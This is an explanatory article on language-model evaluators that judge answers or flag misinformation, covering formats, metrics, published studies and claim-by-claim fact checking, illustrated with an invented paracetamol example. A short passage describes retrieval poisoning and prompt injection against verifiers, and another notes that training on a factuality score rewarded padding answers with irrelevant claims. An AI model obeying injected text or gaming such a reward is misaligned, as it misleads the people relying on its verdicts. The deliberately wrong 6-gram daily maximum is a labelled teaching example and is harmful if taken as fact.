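# Language-model evaluators that detect misinformation or compare answers

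## How language models are used to evaluate outputs

An evaluator is a language model that assesses another language model's output, following a person's written instructions. Papers usually call it an "LLM (large language model) judge". Developers use evaluators to rank models, to choose the best of several candidate answers and to supply the reward signal when training a new model. Some evaluators look for misinformation, false or misleading statements presented as true, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Others compare candidate answers and pick the better one.

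Human judgment remains the usual standard for evaluating outputs, but people are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a text resembles a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for using a model instead: it can evaluate very large numbers of answers, and it can explain its verdicts.

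The use of language models as evaluators has spread quickly in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 42 scored one answer at a time and only 7 compared answers in pairs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that model ratings can replace human ratings in some low-stakes settings, but that expert ratings remain the standard for safety assessment.

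### What an evaluator receives and returns

The evaluator receives a prompt containing the user's question, one or more answers, the criteria and the required verdict format. It may also receive the documents the answers were supposed to be based on. It returns a score, a label or a choice, often with a short explanation.

The wording of the criteria affects the score. The default single-answer prompt that Zheng and colleagues published lists six factors: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The evaluator must combine all six into one number from 1 to 10, so a factual mistake can lower the score of an otherwise full and helpful answer very little.

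*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluator as a base model plus a protocol, which is the procedure and prompts used to run the model. A good result for one evaluator is weak evidence about another, because accuracy depends on both the model and the protocol. The study tested all 375 combinations of 25 open models and 15 protocols against human choices between two answers. The protocol with the best average across all the models ranked only seventh when each protocol was paired with the model that suited it best. In a separate test of 38 models with one simple protocol, accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, which is the same as guessing, to about 86 percent.

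### The formats

In single-item scoring the evaluator sees one answer and gives it a score or label. Papers also call this pointwise, absolute or direct scoring. A short prompt might read:

> Rate the answer below from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness. Explain your reasoning briefly, then give the score.

To rank several answers this way, a developer scores each one separately and sorts the scores.

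Pairwise comparison puts two answers to the same question in one prompt, and the evaluator picks the better or declares a tie:

> Below are two answers to the same question. Which is more accurate? Explain briefly, then reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Zheng and colleagues warn that scoring answers individually may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that these scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judging model changes. However, comparing every pair in a set of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten answers need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. Pairwise verdicts can also change only because the answers appear in a different order, which is called the order effect.

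With three or more answers, a developer can use listwise comparison, in which the evaluator sees them all at once and ranks them:

> Rank the five answers below from most to least accurate. Reply with their letters in order.

A ranking of answers can be built by combining many pairwise comparisons, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions voting and tournaments as ways to do this.

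Reference-guided scoring adds a reference answer, one known to be correct, for the evaluator to compare against:

> The reference answer below is correct. Rate the other answer from 1 to 10 by how well its facts agree with the reference.

A pairwise prompt can also include a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends references for factual tasks where the evaluator may lack reliable knowledge. In a test by Zheng and colleagues on ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. The reference was GPT-4's own earlier solution, which was not guaranteed to be correct.

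Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends single-item scoring for objective questions and comparison for subjective ones, such as tone or persuasiveness. On this view, a summary is either faithful to its source or not, and knowing that it is more faithful than another summary does not establish that it is faithful. Similarly, a pairwise evaluator may prefer one of two answers even when both give a wrong dose. But two answers that give different doses cannot both be right, and an evaluator can notice that disagreement only if it sees them together.

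### Origins

Comparison as a method of measurement is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to turn many "this one is better" verdicts into positions on a scale. His examples included handwriting specimens and weights. The first requirement was to specify what the judges were comparing. Thurstone then allowed for the fact that a person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and used the share of verdicts going each way to measure distance. In the simplest version,

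S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens and x₁₂ is the point on a normal curve that matches the share of verdicts favouring the first. An even split gives a distance of zero. If the first specimen wins 84 percent of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the distance is about 1.4 units, the unit being the spread of judgments about a single specimen. Educators later used comparative judgement to grade student work, a history that *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) connects to pairwise comparison by language models.

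For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. To avoid paying people to mark every answer, they trained a version of GPT-3, called "GPT-judge", to label answers true or false. It was trained on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that humans had marked, and it matched human verdicts on 90 to 96 percent of answers from models left out of its training. Its training data included true and false answers to the same questions, so those figures do not show how well it would judge answers on a new subject.

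By 2023, general-purpose models could grade from written instructions alone. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion such as coherence, had it write evaluation steps, and asked for a score. On news summaries, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.165 for a version of ROUGE.

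MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues released the same year, made both single scores and pairwise verdicts familiar. With ties excluded, GPT-4's pairwise choices on the first part of each question agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The experts, mostly graduate students, were choosing the answer they preferred, so the high agreement shows that GPT-4 could predict preferences but not that it could catch a false statement the experts had missed.

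### Two answers about paracetamol

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. Someone asks how an adult can take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) safely. Answer A makes eight claims in plain prose:

1. Paracetamol relieves mild to moderate pain.
2. It also lowers a fever.
3. The usual adult dose is 500 milligrams to 1 gram.
4. Doses should be at least four hours apart.
5. The maximum for an adult is 4 grams in 24 hours.
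6. Many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol too.
7. An overdose can damage the liver.
8. Anyone who has taken too much needs medical help at once, even if they feel well.

Answer B makes the same claims, except that it wrongly gives the daily maximum as 6 grams. It also sounds more confident, with phrases like "the rule is simple" and "without question". A single-item evaluator gives both answers 9 out of 10.

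Answer B is a subtle failure, meaning that it is mostly right but wrong in a detail that matters. Seven of its eight claims are true, and the wrong number is consistent with them, because a person who takes 1 gram every four hours around the clock does reach 6 grams. The evaluator needs outside evidence or reliable knowledge to find the mistake, because nothing in the answer reveals it.

The equal scores are also a problem because they don't help a developer choose between the answers. Such ties are common. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5's separate scores tied on about 60 percent of 7,000 pairs. A pairwise evaluator would receive both figures, 4 grams and 6 grams, together, but it might still choose B for its confident tone. That tone is a distractor feature, a trait that is irrelevant to the question but sways the verdict.

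### Four kinds of fault

Answer B's daily maximum is a false claim: it conflicts with the facts, whatever any document says.

Being unsupported by the source is a different fault from being false. Suppose the chatbot had to answer from a leaflet that never mentions cold remedies. Claim 6 would then be true but unsupported. A leaflet with a misprint, on the other hand, could support the false 6-gram figure. Evaluators confuse these two faults. Yan describes a test called HaluEval in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to spot invented material. More than half of the failures involved statements that were true but conflicted with the supplied text.

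True statements can also mislead. "Millions of people take paracetamol every day without a prescription" is accurate, but as a reply to someone asking whether a few extra tablets matter, it suggests that they don't. An evaluator that checks only whether the sentence is true will pass it and miss the false conclusion a reader would draw.

Checking each sentence of an answer for errors cannot reveal a missing warning. Without claims 6 and 8, Answer A would still contain nothing false, yet a reader with a cold might take a second product containing the same drug. The definition of truthfulness that Lin and colleagues adopted also overlooks omissions, because it counts any answer that asserts nothing false as truthful. A model that replies "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score, so they also measured whether answers were informative. Their best model was truthful on 58 percent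 of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21 percent. The human participant was truthful on 94 percent and both truthful and informative on 87 percent.

### False statements in chatbot answers in 2026

An analysis published in August 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact shows that language models still make false statements. From February, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim they were checking, once shortly before publishing their own article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before the articles appeared and six after. Many involved pictures or video. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

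When reporters asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, it correctly answered that no such reports existed. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Anyone who checked only the main point would have judged the reply correct. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to the mayor of New York after the fact check came out, but its new answer denied that he was the mayor.

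OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface rather than the consumer version of ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its current website consistently debunked the same claims. Full Fact replied in part that outsiders cannot tell which version people are using. Full Fact also gave no total number of questions, so its count does not provide an error rate. The count is good evidence that such errors occur and of the forms they take, but poor evidence of how often users of the newest models will encounter them.

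Researchers judged half of five chatbots' answers about health "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). The chatbots used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Measuring how well an evaluator finds errors

Four measures describe an evaluator that flags errors:

- Recall is the share of real errors that it flags.
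- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.
- Specificity is the share of error-free items that it leaves unflagged.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

Answers A and B together contain sixteen claims, one of them false. Three imaginary evaluators would score as follows.

| What the evaluator flags | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
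|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | undefined | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| B's daily maximum and one true claim | 100% | 50% | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| Every claim | 100% | 6% | 0% | 6% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy gives the single false claim as much weight as the fifteen true ones combined, so it can distinguish the evaluator that finds the dangerous number from the one that misses it. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, cannot distinguish them.

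Balanced accuracy can be high even when most of an evaluator's warnings are false alarms. If an evaluator with 90 percent recall and 90 percent specificity checks 1,600 claims, 100 of them false, it flags 90 of the false claims and 150 true ones, so its precision is 37.5 percent. Precision falls further as false claims become rarer, while balanced accuracy stays at 90 percent.

An evaluator can be good at recognising accurate outputs but miss many inaccurate ones. In one early experiment that Yan describes, GPT-3.5 checked news summaries against their articles. It recognised more than 95 percent of the consistent summaries but caught only 30 to 60 percent of the inconsistent ones. Overall accuracy on a set of mostly consistent summaries would have hidden this weakness.

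## Deciding what counts as false and what evidence the evaluator sees

Anyone building a misinformation evaluator first has to decide what it should flag. The evaluator needs a way to tell false statements from true ones, but it doesn't have to work out whether anyone meant to deceive. Judging how believable a text is can be a tempting shortcut.

### Why credibility is a poor stand-in for falsity

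Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, used this shortcut to collect misleading texts and then checked the collection. They asked four language models for confident false narratives about recent events in elections, public services, health, finance and education. GPT-4o-mini then judged each text from the viewpoint of an average online reader, scoring its credibility from 0 to 1 and answering yes or no on whether people would share it. They did not ask it whether the text was true. A text passed if it scored at least 0.60 and received a "yes", and 8,201 of 10,794 did.

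Two annotators then audited 150 of the accepted texts. They found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. All eight misleading texts contained a made-up statistic from one of the researchers' own prompt settings. On the 60 texts that both annotators read, they often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which were problematic. With a sample of 150, the actual rate of verifiably false texts could still be as high as about 2.5 percent. Even so, the generators had mostly failed to write falsehoods, and the credibility scores did not show this.

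The same filter also let falsehoods through. For a later experiment, Kanaan and colleagues had two models write 980 candidate false notices that told the reader to do something. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77 to 88 percent of those about logistics, such as changed schedules and locations, but none of 400 about consumer finance and one of 400 about disaster relief. The filter's scores separate texts that look like scams from texts that look like ordinary announcements, and a false change of venue looks like a real one. In the paracetamol example, Answer B's limit of 6 grams a day would easily pass the filter.

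The audit's four categories make a better starting point for an evaluator's instructions. The prompt should define "false", "unsupported" and "misleading" separately. It should also let the evaluator reply that it cannot tell, or the evaluator will have to guess. Whether the evaluator can apply any of these labels depends on the evidence available to compare the answer with.

### What changes when the evaluator sees the source

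Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested the effect of changing only what the evaluator saw. All three authors work at the company Hosho. They used seven public datasets covering tasks such as question answering, summarising, translation and following instructions. In the basic comparison, the same model assessed the same output with the same prompt, once without the material the output was supposed to respect and once with it. The correct verdicts came from the datasets' own human labels or automatic checks.

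In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system being tested retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. This reads like sensible caution, and an evaluator given only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the evaluator was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, potentially up to $500.

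The pattern held across 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With it, they had balanced accuracies between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but the choice of model changed the score without the document by at most 0.022, about a tenth of what the document added.

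Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. On answers that contained no errors, evaluators marked 73 to 80 percent of the text as wrong without the source and 25 to 57 percent with it. It is less certain whether the source also helped them find more errors. In a test with 562 errors marked by people, the share found with the source rose from 65 to 91 percent when a small language model decided whether each complaint matched a real error, but fell slightly, from 95 to 92 percent, under a stricter rule based on quoted text. The stricter rule counted an error as found if the evaluator quoted the faulty passage, even if the complaint missed what was wrong with it, which favours an evaluator that quotes nearly everything.

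On some tasks, seeing the source helped the evaluator only slightly or made it worse. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In translation from English, showing the English sentence lowered the share of errors the evaluator found by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English sentence drew the evaluator's attention to whether the meaning carried over and away from faults in the translated text itself.

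Evidence and instructions had different effects in a test on 166 answers. Showing the evaluator the source raised recall by about 32 points, while stating the requirements an answer had to meet removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer. This breakdown came after a broader prediction about the same data had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable clauses in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the bar they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory, which treats an evaluator as a control device like a thermostat, were wrong. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they wrote them. The gap between evaluators with and without the source is better supported. They predicted it, it appeared with all three models, and the main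 figures rest on labels that other people had already published.

### When a reference answer helps and when it harms

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, and it is shorter than the source. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the reference answer could replace the source when Gemini 2.5 Flash checked sentences in news summaries and answers to questions that have a single correct answer. For the news summaries, the reference was a summary written by a person.

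| What the evaluator saw besides the output | Balanced accuracy, news summaries | Balanced accuracy, single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

On the news summaries, giving the evaluator a good reference summary along with the article undid most of the article's benefit. The evaluator wrongly flagged 31 percent of correct sentences with the article alone and 70 percent with both. This is probably because two good summaries of one article select different facts, and the evaluator apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors even when the article supported them. Comparing two short summaries may also be easier than finding the right passage in an article, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

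On single-answer questions, the evaluator did better with the reference than with the source. Part of that advantage arises because a correct answer simply repeats the reference. But the evaluator also caught more of the wrong answers, 88 percent with the reference and 85 percent with the source. A reference dose of "4 grams in 24 hours" would therefore help expose Answer B's mistake. But a full model answer about paracetamol could lead the evaluator to flag a true and useful sentence just because the model answer left it out.

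### How much of the source the evaluator needs

Kumar and colleagues gave the evaluator only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11 percent of the text. The evaluator kept 98 percent of the recall it had with the whole source, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the researchers' target. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each reported error reduced false alarms to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point. Asking the evaluator to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on long-document summaries from 0.700 to 0.665. The short-extract and citation results come from a single run with one evaluator on 166 answers.

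For some tasks, a small entailment model, which only checks whether one statement follows from another, could replace the usual language model as evaluator. Kumar and colleagues linked many such checks into a graph connecting claims to evidence. On 390 answers based on retrieved passages, the graph found 92.7 percent of the errors, compared with 91.5 percent for the language model that saw the same source, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries that paraphrase, where it seems to have treated any change of wording as a lack of support. It flagged 96 percent of the faulty summaries but also 92 percent of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522.

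An evaluator without the right material can make answers worse if a system acts on its feedback. In one experiment, models revised their own answers after reading an evaluator's report, and a program checked whether the revisions followed the original instructions. The original answers met 84 percent of the requirements. Feedback from an evaluator that had seen only the answer reduced this to 70 percent, while simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87 percent. Many of the requirements broken in revision were ones the evaluator had wrongly reported as unmet. An evaluator that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm.

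The question-answering version is closer to ordinary use, because the evaluator saw the question and lacked only the source. Correct answers fell from 77 to 73 percent after its feedback, about the same as after an instruction to revise with no feedback. When the evaluator had the source, Gemini's feedback brought no clear gain, while Claude Haiku 4.5's raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points.

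### Judging from memory

An evaluator that sees only an answer can still check it against what it learned in training. A model that has learned the 4-gram limit can recognize that Answer B is false without the leaflet. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, tested how much this kind of knowledge helps. They first asked 12 models multiple-choice questions to find out which facts each one knew. They then showed each model a machine-written passage arguing for a false version of a fact and asked whether the passage was misinformation. The table gives the share of passages with simple factual errors that each of six of these models identified as misinformation.

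| Model | When it knew the fact | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57% | 44% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 9% |

The 12 models scored between 2 and 13 points lower when they did not know the fact. Peng and colleagues conclude that models can also pick up on inconsistencies within a passage, which may be part of the explanation. But the scores cover only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would get 100 percent. The smallest Qwen model beat one more than twice its size by 59 points, a gap that is hard to explain by knowledge. It may just have been more inclined to answer "yes". Without the false-alarm rate on true passages, the figures are not evidence that any of these models, all from 2024, was a good evaluator from memory.

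A small change to the prompt can also affect how much an evaluator relies on memory. When Kumar and colleagues hid the question from an evaluator that had no source, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, although they had expected it to fall. The evaluator flagged 54 percent of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20 percent when it saw the answer alone. The question may have led the model to generate its own answer and mark anything different as wrong. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

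If evaluators do work this way, they should be least reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves. *No Free Labels* (2025) supports this. It corrected the faulty reference answers in MT-Bench, added 160 business and finance questions with expert-written references, and found that a model's ability to answer a question significantly affected how well its judgments of correctness matched human ones. This is a problem because developers most want help with questions that are hard for the evaluator too.

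Supplying the right answer solves this only if the evaluator uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 evaluators to grade against whatever reference they received, so an answer that matched the new reference should have counted as correct. On science questions, swapping in a random wrong answer of the same type cut GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the evaluator's own answer. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

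Developers usually supply a reference because it is more reliable than the model's memory, though there is some merit in a model refusing to mark a false answer as correct. Newer models cope much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and a version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation of language-model evaluators, but that is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 result.

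### Events after the training cutoff

A model's training data can't help it check claims about events after its training cutoff, the date at which the data end. They can also cause errors, because a fact that was right at the cutoff may have changed. An evaluator whose training data name the previous holder of an office may mark the correct name as wrong, and the results with swapped references suggest that some models would do so even if given the new name. Full Fact recorded Grok denying that the mayor of New York held that office, which could be a mistake of this sort.

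Tests built on well-known hoaxes can overstate how well models detect misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues asked models to rate credibility on a seven-point scale. Three models rated credible news more than two points higher than false claims taken from fact-checking archives. In another comparison, which included two of those models and a third, the gap between genuine information and the generated narratives about events after the models' training cutoffs was only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Most of those narratives turned out to be true, so the small gap does not show that the models missed falsehoods. But the large gap may overstate the models' ability, because their training data could have included some of the archived claims or the rebuttals. A fairer test would use new claims whose truth people have checked.

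### Conflicting sources and unreliable search results

Developers can supply recent documents or let the evaluator search for them, but the sources may disagree. Peng and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly from memory and asked them again beside a single false passage. Among replies that gave either the right answer or the passage's false one, fewer than a fifth were right. When the prompt also included a true passage, the models did much better, and generally favored the passage that matched what they had learned in training. This tendency helps when what the model learned is correct, but if a fact has changed since the training cutoff, it could make the evaluator prefer the outdated document. It is therefore worth including each document's date and publisher and asking the evaluator to report disagreements.

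These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose evaluators stuck to their own beliefs when the reference contradicted them. But the tasks differed, and a passage of about 500 words arguing for a false answer may be more persuasive than a bare name in a grading prompt. Neither result justifies assuming that evaluators will always favor evidence in the prompt over their own beliefs, or that they never will.

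Retrieving evidence can still help a great deal. Peng and colleagues had models look up a suspect passage's main subject on Wikipedia, write their own passage from what they found, and compare the two. With this method, LLaMA3-8B identified 71 percent of the false passages containing simple factual errors, up from 18 percent. When it was given the Wikipedia description without the comparison, it identified only 23 percent. But the method made Qwen2.5-14B slightly worse at spotting false passages about changes over time, which it was already good at.

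A search that returns irrelevant documents along with the right one does less harm than a search that misses the right one. When Kumar and colleagues hid the correct source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents, recall fell by 2 to 5 points. When they replaced it with the source for a different question, the evaluator raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 when it had the correct source and 12.4 when it had no source. Recall was also higher than with no source, probably because the evaluator flagged more of everything. They took all these documents from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a live search would find the right document.

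Search results can also be deliberately false. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant false documents where a system will look for evidence, or that push such documents up the rankings. Rewording a claim can change which documents a search finds. A verifier can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model. An evaluator that finds a planted page giving 6 grams as the daily limit for paracetamol would have apparent support for Answer B, and more such pages would make it more confident. Requiring the evaluator to cite the passage behind each verdict, including verdicts that a claim is true, at least lets a person see that the support came from an unknown website and not from a medicines regulator.

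## Checking an answer claim by claim

An evaluator with good evidence can still read an answer as a whole and give it a single verdict. Claim checking splits the answer into separate factual claims and gives each its own verdict, so a person can see which statement failed and which document contradicts it. It has five steps:

1. Extract the factual claims from the answer.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
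3. Find evidence that bears on it.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a decision about the whole answer.

Suppose Answer B, the paracetamol answer with the wrong daily maximum, says, "The rule is simple: never go above 6 grams of it in a day." Extraction keeps the limit and drops the opening phrase. Rewriting gives "The maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is 6 grams in 24 hours." A search finds a medicines regulator's leaflet that gives 4 grams, so the evidence contradicts the claim. The rewritten claim no longer has the confident tone that might have swayed an evaluator reading the whole answer.

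### How the method developed

Min and colleagues released FActScore in 2023 to score biographies written by language models. It splits a biography into "atomic facts", statements that each contain one piece of information, checks them against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Its way of extracting facts suits only biographies, according to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

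SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the method to other subjects in 2024. A language model writes web searches for each fact and judges the fact from the results. SAFE also rewrites vague references and removes claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check discarded many claims worth checking.

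MiniCheck, also from 2024, made the fourth step cheaper. It is a small model of 770 million parameters, trained on artificial factual errors to decide whether a document supports a claim. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost, according to Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*

*ElementCheck* (2026) describes two later systems that cut costs further. VeriFastScore trains an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and check all the claims in about one pass, using evidence collected beforehand. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the search when the model is already confident, and gathers longer documents instead of search snippets. Skipping the search saves money, but the model then judges those claims from memory.

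### Where the steps go wrong

Language models rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers. They found one claim that misstated the answer and 13 that a reader could not understand without the surrounding text.

The list of claims is less stable than you might expect from those figures. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists from fewer than half of them. Two of the researchers also audited 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims. The list affects the score because each claim usually counts equally, so splitting one true sentence into three claims makes a false sentence elsewhere in the answer count for less.

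The second step can be elaborate. For a Japanese benchmark, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, 2026) had a model split chatbots' answers into claims. The model also replaced pronouns with names, restored missing dates and comparisons, added unstated background, and checked that evidence could settle each resulting claim. The benchmark contains 1,913 claims from answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media.

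A developer could skip the rewriting and give the evaluator each claim with the original question and answer. This worked badly for the four small open models that Niwa and colleagues tested. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54 percent of claims as supported when it had the passage that settled each claim, and 93 percent when it also had the question and full answer, despite instructions to judge only the claim. It apparently treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

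Models that perform similarly when given the evidence can differ more when they have to find it. Niwa and colleagues scored six models by macro-F1, which here averages performance over the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". All six scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the deciding passage, but their scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find it among extracts from up to ten web pages. A test that supplies the right passage will therefore overstate how well some evaluators would do with search results.

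The evidence used can matter more than the model being tested. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed. Passages from the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. If VeriScore finds no support for a true claim, it gives that claim the same label as a false one.

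The way unsettled claims are counted can change a result substantially. Human annotators in the Japanese study found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 that the available evidence could not settle. The share of supported claims is 53 percent if the unsettled claims count as errors and 79 percent if they are left out. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem.

### Turning the verdicts into a score

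Let T be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K a target number of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues give the usual formulas:

Precision: P = S / T

Recall at K: R = min(1, S / K)

F1 at K: F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Precision and recall here describe the answer rather than the evaluator. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are supported, and recall is how close the answer comes to the target number of supported claims.

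Recall is needed because precision alone favours answers that make almost no claims. Amatya and colleagues trained the same base model with five methods meant to make it more factual. One of them, FAITH, had the highest precision of the five, 0.374, but its biographies averaged 0.6 claims and its recall was only 0.019.

With a target of ten supported claims, the paracetamol answers score as follows. The last two rows show variations on the original answers.

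| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully correct | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| B, wrong daily maximum | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| A, but wrongly denying that paracetamol lowers a fever | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B with two more true claims | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The dangerous mistake lowers Answer B's score by exactly as much as a mistake about fever would. With two more true claims, even trivial ones, B scores higher than the fully correct answer, although a reader who follows B could still take 6 grams a day.

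The target number of claims is also partly arbitrary. With a target of seven, Answer B has full recall and an F1 of 0.93. Amatya and colleagues set their targets at the median number of claims from a group of models, and found that using a different group could change the F1 of the same answer by more than 0.1.

In the same study, each method that wrote long answers padded about two fifths of them with claims that were true but irrelevant to the question. Removing such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general instructions. Those drops are upper limits, because the human audit found that only 55 percent of the claims the filter removed were irrelevant. Padding becomes a bigger problem when a developer trains a model on the score. One training method, FactGRPO, based its reward mainly on the number and share of supported claims, and answers with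 more irrelevant true claims received higher rewards.

### Making serious errors count for more

A developer can give each claim a weight according to the harm it could do if it were wrong:

Weighted precision = total weight of supported claims / total weight of all claims

If the daily maximum has a weight of 10 and the other seven claims have a weight of 1, Answer B's score falls from 0.875 to 7/17, or 0.41. But a developer has to set the weights before knowing which claim is wrong, and mistakes about the size of a dose, the time between doses or getting help after an overdose could also injure someone. If those three claims also have a weight of 10, Answer B scores 34/44, or 0.77. The weighted score is still an average, so other important claims that are correct can offset the false one.

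A "no serious error" rule avoids averaging. The developer marks certain kinds of claim as serious, such as doses and emergency advice, and an answer fails if the evidence contradicts any of them. Answer B fails however many true claims it contains. But one mistaken verdict can fail a good answer. If an evaluator wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with four serious claims, all true, has a 19 percent chance of failing. It makes sense to have a person review failed answers and those with a serious claim that the evidence doesn't settle.

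Evaluators may also be worse at judging the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark whether each claim directly answered the question or only added related information. All six models were less accurate on the direct answers, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6 percent, but scored 67.0 percent on direct answers, below GPT-5.1's 70.7 percent. The overall figures mostly reflect accuracy on supplementary claims, which outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1.

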